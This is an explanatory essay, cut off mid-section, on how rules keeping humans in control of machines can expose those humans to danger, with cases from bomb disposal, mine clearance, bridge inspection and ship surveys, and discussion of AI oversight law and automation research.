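# When keeping humans in control moves the hazard onto those humans

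## How human control can endanger the person in control

Human oversight is a person's power to approve, watch, correct or stop what a machine does. Laws and workplace rules often require it where a machine's mistake could kill or injure someone. The overseer sometimes has to stand close to the danger to use this power, and may suffer a wound, a dose of radiation or an infection that they would have avoided had the machine worked alone. Overseers can also be harmed at a distance, through exhaustion or blame for an accident they had little chance of preventing.

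An incident in Afghanistan illustrates the bodily danger. Michael Danylec, a US Air Force bomb disposal technician, and his team went to remove a suspected homemade bomb from a culvert, a drainage channel under a road, in Kandahar Province. Griffith, in *Courageous Airman receives Purple Heart*, recounts that Danylec first tried to disarm the bomb with a remote-controlled robot, but could not see inside the culvert to rule out further explosives. He put on a protective suit and walked up to look. He found no more explosives inside, but then stepped on a second bomb outside the culvert. The blast broke the bones of his right foot so badly that surgery was impossible. He crawled clear and briefed his second in command, who then had to go down and deal with what remained. Danylec received the Purple Heart, the American medal for troops wounded in action, on 16 September 2011, according to the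 date on the photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Courageous Airman recieves Purple Heart*.

### Autonomy, oversight, hazard, exposure and risk

A machine's autonomy is the range of steps it may take without a person deciding or approving them. A robot that may drive itself up to a suspect car, but must wait for a technician's command before it cuts a wire, is autonomous only in its driving. Engineers often use the word for a capability instead. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for radioactive and other hazardous sites, defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions without human intervention. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it only reacts to the temperature. A robot vacuum cleaner does if it can put off cleaning because someone is asleep. A machine may be able to make decisions without being permitted to,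 and a careless employer may permit a machine to act alone when it lacks that ability.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor a system and intervene, and which succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It has three main forms. In the first, which specialists call a human "in the loop", a person approves each step, as when a technician must press a button before a robot fires at a bomb. A human "on the loop" watches and can stop the machine, as a test driver does in a self-driving car. A human "over the loop" sets limits in advance, as when a hospital decides which scans its software may report alone and reviews the results every month.

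Each form of human control has a weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Step-by-step approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. Watching depends on vigilance, which fades. Someone who only sets limits and reviews totals learns late of harm to individuals. The forms also differ in how much they tie the overseer to a time and place. Overseers can set limits from an office weeks beforehand, but they have to approve a step when it happens.

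How much the overseer can change also matters. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car's route planner. A driver who is offered one route to accept or refuse can only halt the process, while a driver who is offered several, or is consulted from the start about when and where to travel, helps shape the result. They call the halt-only arrangement "trivial monitoring", though they accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. Someone who stands next to a dangerous machine with only a stop button is fully exposed to the danger but has little control over what the machine does.

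A hazard is a potential source of injury or ill health, such as the explosive under the road in Kandahar. Exposure means being in a place or role where a hazard can reach you. The technician at the culvert is exposed, while a colleague who steers the robot from behind cover has very little exposure. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), a law on machinery, defines an exposed person more narrowly and purely by location, as anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone. That works for blasts and moving blades, but the wider definition includes roles because a doctor who signs off a machine's diagnosis can be sued without ever entering a danger zone.

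The machinery directive and the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) both define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Safety analysts can state the probability per task, per hour or per year, and the number depends on which they choose. If each approach to a bomb carried a one-in-1,000 chance of serious injury (an invented figure), a technician who made twenty approaches a year would face a yearly chance of about 2 percent.

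### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the argument that human control can endanger the person in control runs as follows.

1. Rules and designs restrict a machine's autonomy most tightly at the steps where a mistake would cost most.
2. The place where such a step happens is often also the most dangerous place for a person to be.
3. The restriction keeps a person at that step.
4. No equally good check is available from a safe distance.

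Therefore, in such cases, the restriction puts that person in danger.

The idea that restrictions should follow the stakes has good support, at least as a design principle. *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Similarly, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, want a person actively involved in high-risk and medium-risk decisions but accept lighter supervision for low-risk work, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes the doubtful ones to a human. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that when an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, a review afterwards comes too late, so a person has to be able to intervene beforehand, for example by confirming the action.

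These are prescriptions, and the European ones do not yet bind most of the systems they cover. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. In practice, a regulator or employer might restrict every step equally, restrict the steps that people have always done by hand, or leave the gravest step to the machine because nobody could act in time, as with an airbag. Any of these would make the first premise false.

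Serious mistakes do not always happen in places that are dangerous to the overseer. In bomb disposal they do, because the same explosive makes an error serious and the location deadly. But the irreversible actions that *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists are sending emails to outsiders, making payments, altering live databases and releasing software. Someone who approves a wrong payment from a desk is not injured by it. The second premise fails wherever a mistake does its damage far away or much later. The argument about bodily danger therefore covers only part of human oversight, chiefly physical work near a hazard and vehicles in which the overseer rides.

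Whether a restriction keeps a person at the scene depends on how its drafters worded it and how employers apply it. A person can have authority over a step without being present where it happens. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and that they can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. It does not require them to be physically present. An overseer who may give the order from another building can satisfy such a rule without going near the hazard, and the third premise is then false, if "at that step" means at the scene. In bomb disposal, much depends on how the rules treat deciding, acting and being present. The overseer has even less need to be nearby if the machine can bring itself to a safe stop, where waiting for a human does little harm, because the overseer no longer has to be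 there at the critical second.

Engineers can make the fourth premise false more easily than the others. Danylec walked to the culvert because he could not see inside it from where he was. A second camera on a longer arm might have let him stay behind cover. "Equally good" is also a high standard. A remote check that misses a few more errors than a person on the spot may still be the better choice once the danger to that person is counted, and a break-even calculation can quantify the comparison.

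### Not allowed and not able

The argument also depends on the machine being able to do the dangerous step if allowed. If it could not, lifting the restriction would not make the person any safer. A person may remain at a dangerous step because a rule or policy forbids the machine to act, or because the machine cannot act well enough. The two situations look the same from outside, but only in the first is the danger caused by oversight itself.

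Danylec's injury resulted from the machine's limits. Griffith describes a robot that could not give its operator the view he needed, and describes no rule that restricted the robot. In two similar London cases, officers could have sent in a robot but used their authority to keep it out, putting themselves in danger because they judged that working by hand was safer for everyone. On 29 June 2007 Paul Humphrey, an explosives officer with the Metropolitan Police, found a large bomb of gas cylinders, petrol and loose metal in a car outside a nightclub. According to the citation in Scoop's *Commendation for Bravery*, he concluded that the usual remote robot, known as the "wheel barrow", was likely to set off the bomb in such a confined space, and he disarmed it by hand over an hour and a half. An officer named Wright, whose citation appears in The London Gazette (2007), made the same judgement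 about a second vehicle and worked on it alone for two hours with hand tools.

Two thought experiments help show whether the rule requiring human control or the machine's limitations put the person in danger. If the rule were dropped and the machine stayed the same, but the person would still have to go into danger, the rule is not what endangers them. If the machine became excellent and the person would still have to go because the rule remained, the rule is then the cause.

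Real cases can be mixed. A regulator may forbid a machine to act because it is unreliable, and the ban then mostly reflects the machine's limits. But the ban may remain after engineers overcome those limits. It may also help preserve them, since a manufacturer has little reason to perfect a robot for a step that customers aren't allowed to let it take.

The remedies differ as well. If a rule causes the danger, the people who wrote it can change it or let the overseer work from elsewhere. If the machine causes it, someone has to pay for a better one. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends giving priority to automating tasks that could harm operators, even when this costs more. A leftover task, meaning work that stays with people because the machine cannot do it or is not allowed to, may therefore persist for lack of money rather than because of law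 or technology.

### Bodily, psychological and legal harm

Bodily harm includes wounds, radiation, infection and crashes, and it generally requires the overseer to be near the hazard.

Human control can also cause psychological harm to the person in control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe people who approve so many requests from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) that they stop paying attention to what they approve, and who lose skills because the software does the work that used to exercise them. Lisanne Bainbridge had already described in 1983 how automation leaves operators least prepared when they most need to step in. Much of the recent research that Mitchell and colleagues review concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as essay writers and programmers,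 so it applies less directly to full-time supervisors. If they are right, though, this decline harms both the overseer and everyone who relies on the overseer to notice errors.

Legal harm means liability, discipline or public blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Chiodo and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

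### Why people insist on human control

Human control exists because machine errors hurt other people. Under Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain despite other safeguards. Gaube and colleagues note that many fields regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Testing a machine beforehand does not remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues criticise current practice, but they point out that developers build AI agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions or every way the agents could fail, and some failures will be irreversible.

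On this view, taking the overseer away may just move the danger to someone else. Coalition troops often travelled the road above Danylec's culvert. If the team had trusted the robot's incomplete view and declared the road clear, the next patrol would have faced the risk instead of him, unaware of it and without protective suits. Humphrey faced a more acute version of the same choice, because he expected the robot to cause a large fireball outside a nightclub.

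This reply is strong and seems hard to answer in general terms. Its strength in a given job depends on how often the overseer prevents harm, because an overseer who prevents none is put in danger without protecting anyone. Gaube and colleagues report that overseers can miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively and introduce errors of their own.

### Four fields

Bomb disposal teams send remote-controlled robots towards explosives but keep the option of sending a person. They are still buying new robots; TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reports that Seattle's squad paid $360,000 for a four-legged one. In hazardous places such as radioactive plants, machines do part of the inspection and people do the rest. The person overseeing a partly automated car sits inside it and may have to take over the driving at short notice. Clinical staff work beside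 machines that scan, treat and diagnose patients, and are responsible for the results.

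## Bomb disposal: deciding, acting and being present

A rule that keeps a human in control of a dangerous step can require a person to decide whether the step goes ahead, to carry it out, or to be there when it happens. In most manual work one person does all three. A surgeon, for example, chooses where to cut, makes the cut and stands at the table. But these roles can be separated. A magistrate who authorises a police search doesn't carry it out or attend, and a fire warden on a welding job is present but does none of the welding.

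An explosion injures only people near it. If a team can decide and act from behind cover, it can control the bomb at little risk to its members. Bomb disposal units have long organised their work around this principle, and their methods differ mainly in what has to happen close to the bomb.

| Method | Who decides | What acts on the bomb | Who is near the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Technician or supervisor, from cover | A robot that the technician controls | Nobody |
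| Semi-remote | Technician or supervisor | A tool that the technician places by hand and operates from cover | The technician, while placing the tool |
| Manual | Technician, usually with a supervisor's approval | The technician's hands | The technician, throughout |
| Fully autonomous (hypothetical) | The robot, within limits that people set beforehand | The robot | Nobody |

Replacing a bomb squad's remote-controlled robot with a fully autonomous one would change who decides, but nobody is near the bomb in either case. Greater autonomy protects technicians only on jobs where the remote-controlled robot fails and an autonomous one would succeed.

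### The United Nations standards

The United Nations' *Improvised Explosive Device Disposal Standards* (2018) set out how teams working under UN authority should deal with homemade bombs in places too insecure for ordinary humanitarian clearance. The teams may be soldiers, police, contractors or charity staff. Member states can choose to draw on the standards for their own forces.

The standards rank methods by how close they bring a person to the bomb. Teams are to use remote means whenever the tactical situation allows and semi-remote means where it does not. A technician may make a bomb safe by hand only after every other possibility has run out. Anyone who approaches the bomb must spend as little time there as possible and return to remote means when practicable. For instance, if a closed door stops the robot, the technician should open the door, leave and let the robot carry on. None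 of the eight principles that contain these rules mentions machine autonomy.

A technician must also wait a set period before approaching the bomb. Teams may shorten the wait in extreme situations where time is crucial, perhaps because a wounded person is lying beside the bomb. The technician then accepts more danger to save time, and would do so under any rules on robots.

The principle of "one-person risk" allows only one operator inside the assessed danger area at any stage of making the bomb safe. Everyone else stays at a command post, outside the danger area wherever possible, and takes cover when the operator acts on the bomb. Suppose each visit carried a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of an explosion that would kill anybody present. Sending one person instead of two would halve the expected deaths, from two per 1,000 visits to one. But the person who goes would face the same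 odds as before, or slightly worse ones if a lone technician takes longer or has nobody at hand to help, as in Kandahar, where Danylec had to crawl clear on his own.

The danger area is also only an estimate, since there may be a second bomb, as there was for Danylec. The United Nations warns that attackers will watch disposal teams for patterns and weaknesses, and may target the teams themselves. Cordon guards can come under fire too. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, a study of US military technicians and their robots, adds that insurgents have used bombs to lure technicians within range of snipers. Sending a robot in first helps against all of these threats, but it doesn't protect a team whose command post is in the wrong place.

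The standards give the power to decide to someone who need not be near the bomb, so requiring human approval does not by itself send anyone to it. When teams clear open ground or buildings, a supervisor approves every action on a device unless local procedures differ. The supervisor can exercise this "in the loop" oversight by radio from the command post. In American teams, Carpenter describes how members also often advise their leader during a job, because each is considered an expert, and the leader then decides what the group will do. Several people can therefore shape the decision while at most one of them is in danger.

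### Walking up to a bomb and working on it by hand

Humanitarian mine clearance has a stricter rule about working by hand. The International Mine Action Standards govern the removal of landmines and other explosives, usually after a war. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), explains the part of these standards that covers homemade bombs. Its first principle is that technicians should not neutralise these devices by hand, which the United Nations disposal standards permit as a last resort.

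The guide distinguishes a manual action from a manual approach. A technician takes a manual action by physically changing the state of a device while close to it, for example by moving one of its parts by hand. A manual approach means only that the technician has left the control point and moved towards a known or suspected bomb. Even a fingertip search of the ground right beside the device does not count as a manual action.

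The reason for banning manual actions is that any physical change to a device could set it off. Such a ban prevents explosions that technicians might cause with their own hands, but it does not protect them from a timer, an attacker who detonates the bomb remotely, or a second device under their feet. A team can obey the ban and still expose its technician several times in one job, because somebody has to walk up to look, place a tool or check the result.

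How often technicians walk to the bomb depends heavily on whether they have a robot. GICHD explains that a robot can carry out many actions in a row, so the technician has to wait only once before going to confirm by hand that the bomb is safe. Manual and semi-remote methods require a wait between actions. A job that took three semi-remote actions could mean four walks, three to place the tool and one to confirm the result, while a capable robot would reduce this to one. With the invented one-in-1,000 risk per walk, the danger to the technician would fall from about four in 1,000 to one in 1,000. The job would also end sooner, which matters to people waiting to return home.

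The remaining walk is itself a form of oversight, since a person goes to check a robot's work. GICHD notes that the robot's cameras already let the team watch and confirm each action remotely, but there is still a good reason for the final visit. A camera may miss a component that has rolled out of view, and residents could then find it once the cordon opens. The technician also goes when the bomb is least likely to explode. Records of actual jobs would be needed to establish how dangerous this last visit is and how often technicians find something the cameras missed.

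### Why technicians still walk up

Most bomb disposal robots in use have only one arm, so the harder tasks still require a technician beside the device, according to InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on a new robot. Dominic Asquith, a British special forces veteran quoted in the report, says every bomb technician knows the long walk that begins when the robot cannot cope and somebody has to put on the suit. Asquith now works for the company selling the new robot, so he has a reason to emphasise the faults of the old ones. But the problem he describes is easy to recognise, since most people hold a bag steady with one hand while they unzip it with the other.

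Doors and stairs cause similar trouble. A robot may have to turn a handle, push the door and drive through before it swings shut, while its operator watches through cameras. Narrow spaces can block the view, as in Danylec's culvert, or make the robot dangerous to use, as Humphrey judged in London.

Losing the radio link can also force a technician to go forward. A robot that needs a command for every movement is useless once commands stop arriving, and it may be blocking the only way in. If the robot were able and allowed to drive itself back the way it came, the team could recover it without sending anyone in, and people would still make every decision about the bomb.

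Some teams do not have a robot with them. The United Nations standards for clearing open ground call for basic teams, with at least one set of more advanced equipment, including remote means, available at short notice. A team that finds a bomb may have to choose between waiting for the robot and starting without it. The danger then depends on how many robots the organisation has bought and where it keeps them.

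Technicians' attitudes to their robots could also matter. Carpenter interviewed 23 US military disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. They had clear expectations of human team-mates that they did not apply to the robots, but some still attributed human traits to the machines. News stories had already described technicians who became attached to a robot, and Carpenter was concerned that such attachment might influence decisions in the field. A technician who hesitated to sacrifice a robot could take a risk to save it. But the interviews can only show how these personnel think and talk about robots, not how often, if ever, a technician has gone forward to save one.

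### What casualty figures can show

The case for robots would be stronger with good figures on how many technicians they save. Carpenter reports that homemade bombs caused more than 70 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq in 2007 and half of those in Afghanistan. These percentages explain why armies invest in bomb disposal, but they don't measure the danger of the job because they cover all troops, most of whom had nothing to do with it. The robot maker Boston Dynamics says the Dutch military's disposal service carries out 2,000 to 2,500 interventions on average, without stating the period. Calculating a casualty rate would also require a count of injuries, which the company does not give, and neither set of figures isolates the effect of robots.

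Even a full set of records would be hard to interpret. Simply comparing injuries on jobs finished by robots with those on jobs finished by people would overstate the safety benefit of robots, because technicians walk up to the bombs that robots could not handle, which are likely to be better hidden or in more awkward places. Comparisons over time are also difficult because bomb makers change their methods in response to the disposal teams. The most useful measure would probably be the number of manual approaches per 100 jobs of a similar type, before and after a unit received a better robot. Approaches are far more common than injuries, so a change would show up sooner, but the unit would still have to estimate separately how dangerous each approach was.

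### What newer robots change

Armed forces have already bought large robots that deal with some of these obstacles. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, reports that the US Navy and Marines ordered 34 T7 robots in January 2026, for delivery the same year. The US Air Force bought 170 in 2021 and received the first in 2022. The T7 normally has one arm, can lift nearly 300 pounds, climbs stairs and carries several cameras. Its controller vibrates to give the operator a sense of touch. Air Force technicians who trained on it said they preferred it for its battery life, speed and flexibility. The Dutch service has ordered 19 of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots, with an option to buy more over five years.

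These orders are good evidence that military buyers consider the robots useful, but not of how often technicians still have to walk up to a bomb. That depends on the bombs they meet and on how often the robots break down or get stuck.

Other machines have so far appeared mainly in trials. ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025), a reprint of a British Ministry of Defence announcement, describes four days of tests by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs, inspected homemade bombs and made them safe. Drones used AI to detect threats and to watch the cordon for people. Disposal operators praised the equipment and suggested changes. The announcement gives no failure rates, and the robots may do worse in a house full of rubble than on a training site.

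Dstl also paid for a possible solution to the missing arm. L3Harris (2025), which makes the T7, fitted the robot with a strong arm for lifting and a nimbler one for delicate work, and showed it at a two-day event on a Ministry of Defence training site. The company says the two arms could, for example, unzip a backpack.

A robot called Roger imitates the technician more closely. The Californian company Minerva Humanoids built the two-armed machine in five months and unveiled it in October 2026. According to InternetUA, the operator sees through the robot's cameras with a virtual-reality headset and controls both arms, while software handles balance, navigation and getting up after a fall. In its press release, *Minerva Humanoids Emerges From Stealth With $10M Pre-Seed Round* (2026), reposted by FinanzNachrichten, the company promises specialists "full control" from a safe distance. Minerva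 had shown its technology at a NATO bomb disposal centre in Slovakia and tested it at a large airport, but at launch it had not yet begun its first commercial pilots, which were planned for that autumn. Two universities were studying how such a robot would cope with smoke, darkness and failing sensors, all of which a real explosion could cause.

### Restricted autonomy and limited machines in bomb disposal

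Most of the reasons technicians walk up to a bomb would remain even if every rule on autonomy were repealed. A one-armed robot allowed to act alone would still struggle with the zip, and a robot with a blocked camera could not inspect a culvert any better on its own than under an operator's control. Better arms, legs and cameras would let the technician stay behind cover without letting the robot decide what to do with the bomb. Roger's designers took this approach by having software control the robot's footing while a person controls its hands.

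Restrictions matter more where communication fails. If a robot could finish a task by itself but had to wait for approval over a dead radio link, the technician would have to go forward because of the approval requirement. A team could reduce that danger by approving a short sequence of steps in advance, with an instruction to stop and withdraw if anything unexpected happened. The safety of this approach would depend on how well the robot recognises the unexpected. The United Nations standards describe every disposal task as unique and warn against fixed drills, which suggests that such instructions would be difficult to write.

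The final confirmation by hand is justified today because the robot's view is limited. If remote inspection became as reliable as inspection in person, a rule that still required the visit would expose the technician to danger for no benefit.

### Mine clearance after the machine has passed

Minefields are a harder case because a human check can require people to cross the whole hazardous area on foot. Demining machines beat, roll or dig the ground to detonate mines or bring them to the surface. The International Mine Action Standards define clearance as the removal of all mines and other explosive remnants to a specified depth. *Mechanical Demining* (2010), by Sri Lanka's National Steering Committee for Mine Action, applied that definition and concluded that no machine then available could meet it. Machines fail to detonate some devices and miss others where the ground is uneven. They can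 also damage a mine and leave it more sensitive.

After a machine has worked through a minefield to clear it, the Sri Lankan standard requires a follow-up, normally by deminers on foot. They must search at least 15 centimetres deep and remove every mine, fuse and detonator, and any piece of explosive more than 15 millimetres across. Dogs are of limited use at this stage because the machine has scattered traces of explosive over the ground. The follow-up therefore sends people into the minefield, and some of the mines they find may be more dangerous than the ones originally laid.

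Whether the machine makes the deminers safer depends on how many mines it removes and what it does to the others. Let *f* be the share of mines it removes, and let *s* be the factor by which it changes each remaining mine's chance of exploding during the search. The danger to the deminers is then roughly (1 − *f*) × *s* times what it would be in the untouched field. To take invented numbers, a machine that removed 90 percent of the mines and made the rest three times as likely to explode would cut the danger to 0.1 × 3, or 30 percent of the original. If it removed only 60 percent, the danger would rise to 0.4 × 3, or 120 percent, even though most of the mines were gone. The formula leaves out other benefits, such as the removal of undergrowth that hides mines.

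Many programmes give machines a more modest role. In Lebanon, according to the Lebanon Mine Action Center's *NMAS 09.50*, they mostly cut vegetation and prepare the ground so that deminers and dogs can search it faster. The machines can also endanger their own drivers. *Generic SOPs*, a set of model procedures for mechanical demining, shows two machines that anti-tank mines wrecked in the same place. The explosion that wrecked a tank with mine rollers in 1993 was fatal, but nobody was hurt in 2003, when the machine was a 32-ton radio-controlled one. Remote control had taken the driver out of the minefield, but it doesn't protect the deminers who follow on foot.

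The duty to follow up is not universal. In Sri Lanka a machine may dig out the soil to a depth of at least 20 centimetres and carry it away from the minefield for sifting, crushing or inspection. If quality control there is adequate, nobody has to search the original field after the soil goes back, although the guarantee covers only the depth that the machine removed. The driver works from an armoured cab, and other staff keep at least 50 metres away, or 100 metres if they suspect anti-tank mines or larger munitions.

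Deminers may also stay out when a machine is only surveying land for mines. If the machine encounters no hazard, and tests have proved that it can detect and destroy similar hazards in similar conditions, the standard does not necessarily require a follow-up. If it hits a mine, people or dogs must go in. However, *SR CWA 15832* (2008), a European agreement on follow-up work published by Ireland's standards body, NSAI, has a separate clause on when follow-up is unnecessary after a machine has encountered hazards.

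Proving that a machine is good enough takes many test mines. If it destroys all *n* mines in a trial, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a perfect score on 300 mines, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1 percent, and lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 mines without a miss. The result would hold only for the soils and types of mine in the trial. *HMA Global SOPs*, another set of demining procedures, warns readers never to accept a developer's claims about a machine without thorough testing.

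Sri Lanka has its follow-up rule because of the machines' limits. Dropping it now would be a poor way to protect deminers, because farmers and children would walk over whatever the machine had missed, without detectors, training or armour. If the machines became much better, however, the rule itself would put deminers in danger. Unlike the clause on surveys, the clause on clearance within the minefield makes no exception for a machine with a proven record, so deminers would still have to go in until somebody amended it.

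### AI in mine action

Recent work on AI in mine action concentrates on finding explosives and deciding where to send people. The Institute for Security Studies (2025), an African research organisation, argued in November that aerial sensing combined with deep learning could greatly speed up the release of land, at a time when funding for clearance in Africa was falling sharply. GICHD (2025) was more cautious the following month. It reported promising results from field tests of drones and robots, but said that detecting objects below the surface and telling them apart from harmless clutter remained difficult. It also stressed that new tools need testing, accreditation and local procedures before they go into use.

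Accountability is also under discussion. The United Nations Mine Action Service's *NDM-UN29 Summary Report* (2026) lists a side event at that year's meeting of national mine action directors on the ethics and accountability of marketing AI in mine action. Another side event presented a Ukrainian system that uses data to set priorities and is meant to explain its results. Neither event amounts to agreement on when software may declare land free of mines.

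Such software could greatly reduce deminers' exposure if it identified ground they do not need to search. Its most serious mistake would be to mark a mined field as safe, because deminers would not search it and residents would be exposed to the mines. One way to check would be to send a machine over the land first. Sri Lanka already uses demining machines to verify areas where the evidence suggests no threat, and requires a further search only if the machine encounters a hazard.

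## Hazardous inspection: the work machines leave to people

Deminers who search the ground behind a machine are doing a leftover task, one the machine cannot do or is not allowed to do. Inspection creates many such tasks. A drone can photograph the underside of a bridge, but it cannot tap the concrete to check whether it is hollow, so an inspector still goes up with a hammer. Some leftover tasks are only tedious, but others take people to places where they can fall or suffocate.

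### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of leftover tasks, drawing mainly on industrial process plants and partly on aircraft cockpits. Designers who see the human operator as unreliable try to automate the operator's job, but can automate only the parts they know how to. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and may get little support in doing them.

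The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people learn mostly by acting and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual.

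Automation that removes the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. It may also remove the work that newcomers used to learn from. Bainbridge reported a concern that the people then supervising automated plants were relying on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Something similar could happen in inspection. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later restatement of the argument, points out that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at. An engineer who reviews drone photographs has to tell a crack from a stain or scratch, and people who have handled cracked steel are probably better at this. The engineer may also have to find one picture of a crack among thousands of pictures of sound steel, and Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch for rare events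 effectively for more than about half an hour.

It is uncertain how strongly the argument applies to inspection. Bainbridge was mainly concerned with operators of automated industrial plants, who might go months without touching the controls, but a bridge inspector who uses a drone in the morning and a hammer in the afternoon keeps in practice. Bainbridge's suggested remedies, a short spell of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator, also need some adaptation. Practising in a real tank would expose trainees to the danger the machine is there to reduce, so a mock-up on shore would be better.

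### When the leftover part is also the dangerous part

Bainbridge wrote about how difficult the tasks left over from automation are, but they can also be unusually dangerous, because some of the conditions that stop machines from working also injure people. A robot may get stuck in a cramped, dark, rusting tank, where a surveyor may also get trapped or run out of air. But not everything that is dangerous to people stops machines. Drones work easily at heights that are deadly for people, and bomb disposal teams send their robot to the most dangerous place first.

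A machine can save a lot of time without removing much of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship surveyor spends nine hours in open holds, where the risk of death is one in a million per hour, and one hour in a ballast tank, where it is 50 in a million. The whole survey carries a risk of 59 in a million. If a drone takes over the holds, the surveyor spends 90 percent less time in danger, but the risk falls only to 50 in a million, about 15 percent less.

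Loss of practice could wipe out even this gain. If the surveyors learned their skills in the holds, and losing that experience raised the danger of the hour in the tank by more than 18 percent, the survey would be more dangerous than it was before the drone arrived, and an employer who counted only the hours saved would not notice.

### Bridge inspection at arm's length

US federal regulations require inspectors to carry out a "hands-on inspection" of a bridge's nonredundant steel tension members, which means examining them from within arm's length (eCFR, *§ 650.305 Definitions*, as of July 2026). These members are major steel parts under tension whose failure could bring down some or all of the bridge, because no other part would take up the load.

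The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) explains in *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) that such a bridge can collapse suddenly, so inspectors have to find cracks while they are still small. Most fatigue cracks start near the ends of welds, and in hollow box beams these are often on the inside, so inspectors have to go inside wherever they can get in.

Inspectors working close to a bridge hammer its surface to find out whether the material is sound and how far a defect extends. Engineers need this information to calculate how much weight the bridge can carry. Inspectors can also hear unusual noises and notice how the structure responds to traffic. FHWA says drones cannot do these things. Dirt may also hide a crack until somebody cleans it off.

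Drone pictures can be inadequate even for purely visual inspection. In *Findings and Applications*, the National Academies describe a drone that flew inside a truss bridge and photographed the steel plates that connect its members. The pictures showed less detail than an arm's-length inspection would. This model of drone was better suited to judging the bridge's overall condition, such as by looking for distorted members or damaged paint.

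Getting a closer view exposes the inspector to several hazards. Inspectors can fall from lift platforms and ladders, and a passing vehicle may hit someone working in a closed lane. The inside of a box beam is often a confined space, where the air may be unfit to breathe and rescue is slow. Divers who inspect the foundations may face strong currents and poor visibility.

Under the federal rules, even proven technology may only "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. Drones can still take overview photographs, help inspectors see awkward areas during routine inspections, and reduce the time people spend on lifts or beside traffic. If the photographs show a worrying change, an inspector has to investigate it by touch.

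FHWA is more flexible where a person cannot fit or where tests support the alternative. Inspectors may use mirrors, borescopes (thin cameras that fit through small openings) or other remote tools on box beams that have no hatch or are too small to crawl through. Underwater, FHWA accepts sonar for the general, first-level check, but a diver must still do the closer second-level inspection because sonar has not been good enough at showing some small defects. If the dive would be unsafe on the planned date, it can wait until conditions improve. These exceptions suggest that FHWA values human presence for what people can detect, not for its own sake.

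New York has given the dangerous part of one job to machines. The New York State Thruway Authority's *SMART Grant Stage 1 Final Implementation Report* (2026) includes the state's instructions for inspecting high-mast structures, such as the tall poles that carry motorway lights. In one type of inspection, inspectors must examine by hand everything they can reach on foot. They inspect the rest visually, using a drone, or a camera or spotting scope on a tripod. Nobody has to climb the pole, and the hands-on work left to inspectors is the safest part of the job. The national bridge standards do not cover these poles.

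The Thruway Authority, which runs toll roads, also tested drones alongside a conventional inspection team near Buffalo in 2024. It has since shown that a drone can repeat a flight and take the same pictures each time, so software could look for changes between visits. This might reduce the work of searching thousands of images by eye. The authority expects full statewide use of drones to cut the hours highway workers spend in hazardous conditions by 60 percent.

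That figure is a projection of hours, not injuries. The authority intends drones to supplement the inspections the law requires, not to replace them. Much of the remaining 40 percent could therefore be time spent within arm's length of a critical steel member, as with the hour in the ballast tank.

Federal policy now encourages drones but keeps the arm's-length rule. FHWA promotes them as a way to reduce lane closures and the need for people to reach dangerous places. The Thruway Authority says FHWA is also considering whether to allow remote methods under future inspection rules. On 22 December 2025, FHWA stopped paying for Chinese-made drones on federally funded road projects, according to ARTBA's *New federal drone restrictions in place*. Agencies that relied on those drones may have to buy replacements, or send people up more often until they can.

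### Close-up surveys of ships' tanks and holds

Surveyors of bulk carriers and oil tankers work under a similar rule in more dangerous spaces. The international ESP Code requires regular close-up surveys, in which the surveyor normally gets near enough to touch the steel. Technicians often have to measure plate thickness at the same time. A photograph of a rusty plate shows its surface but not how much sound metal remains underneath. A surveyor on the spot can scrape away the rust and ask for another measurement.

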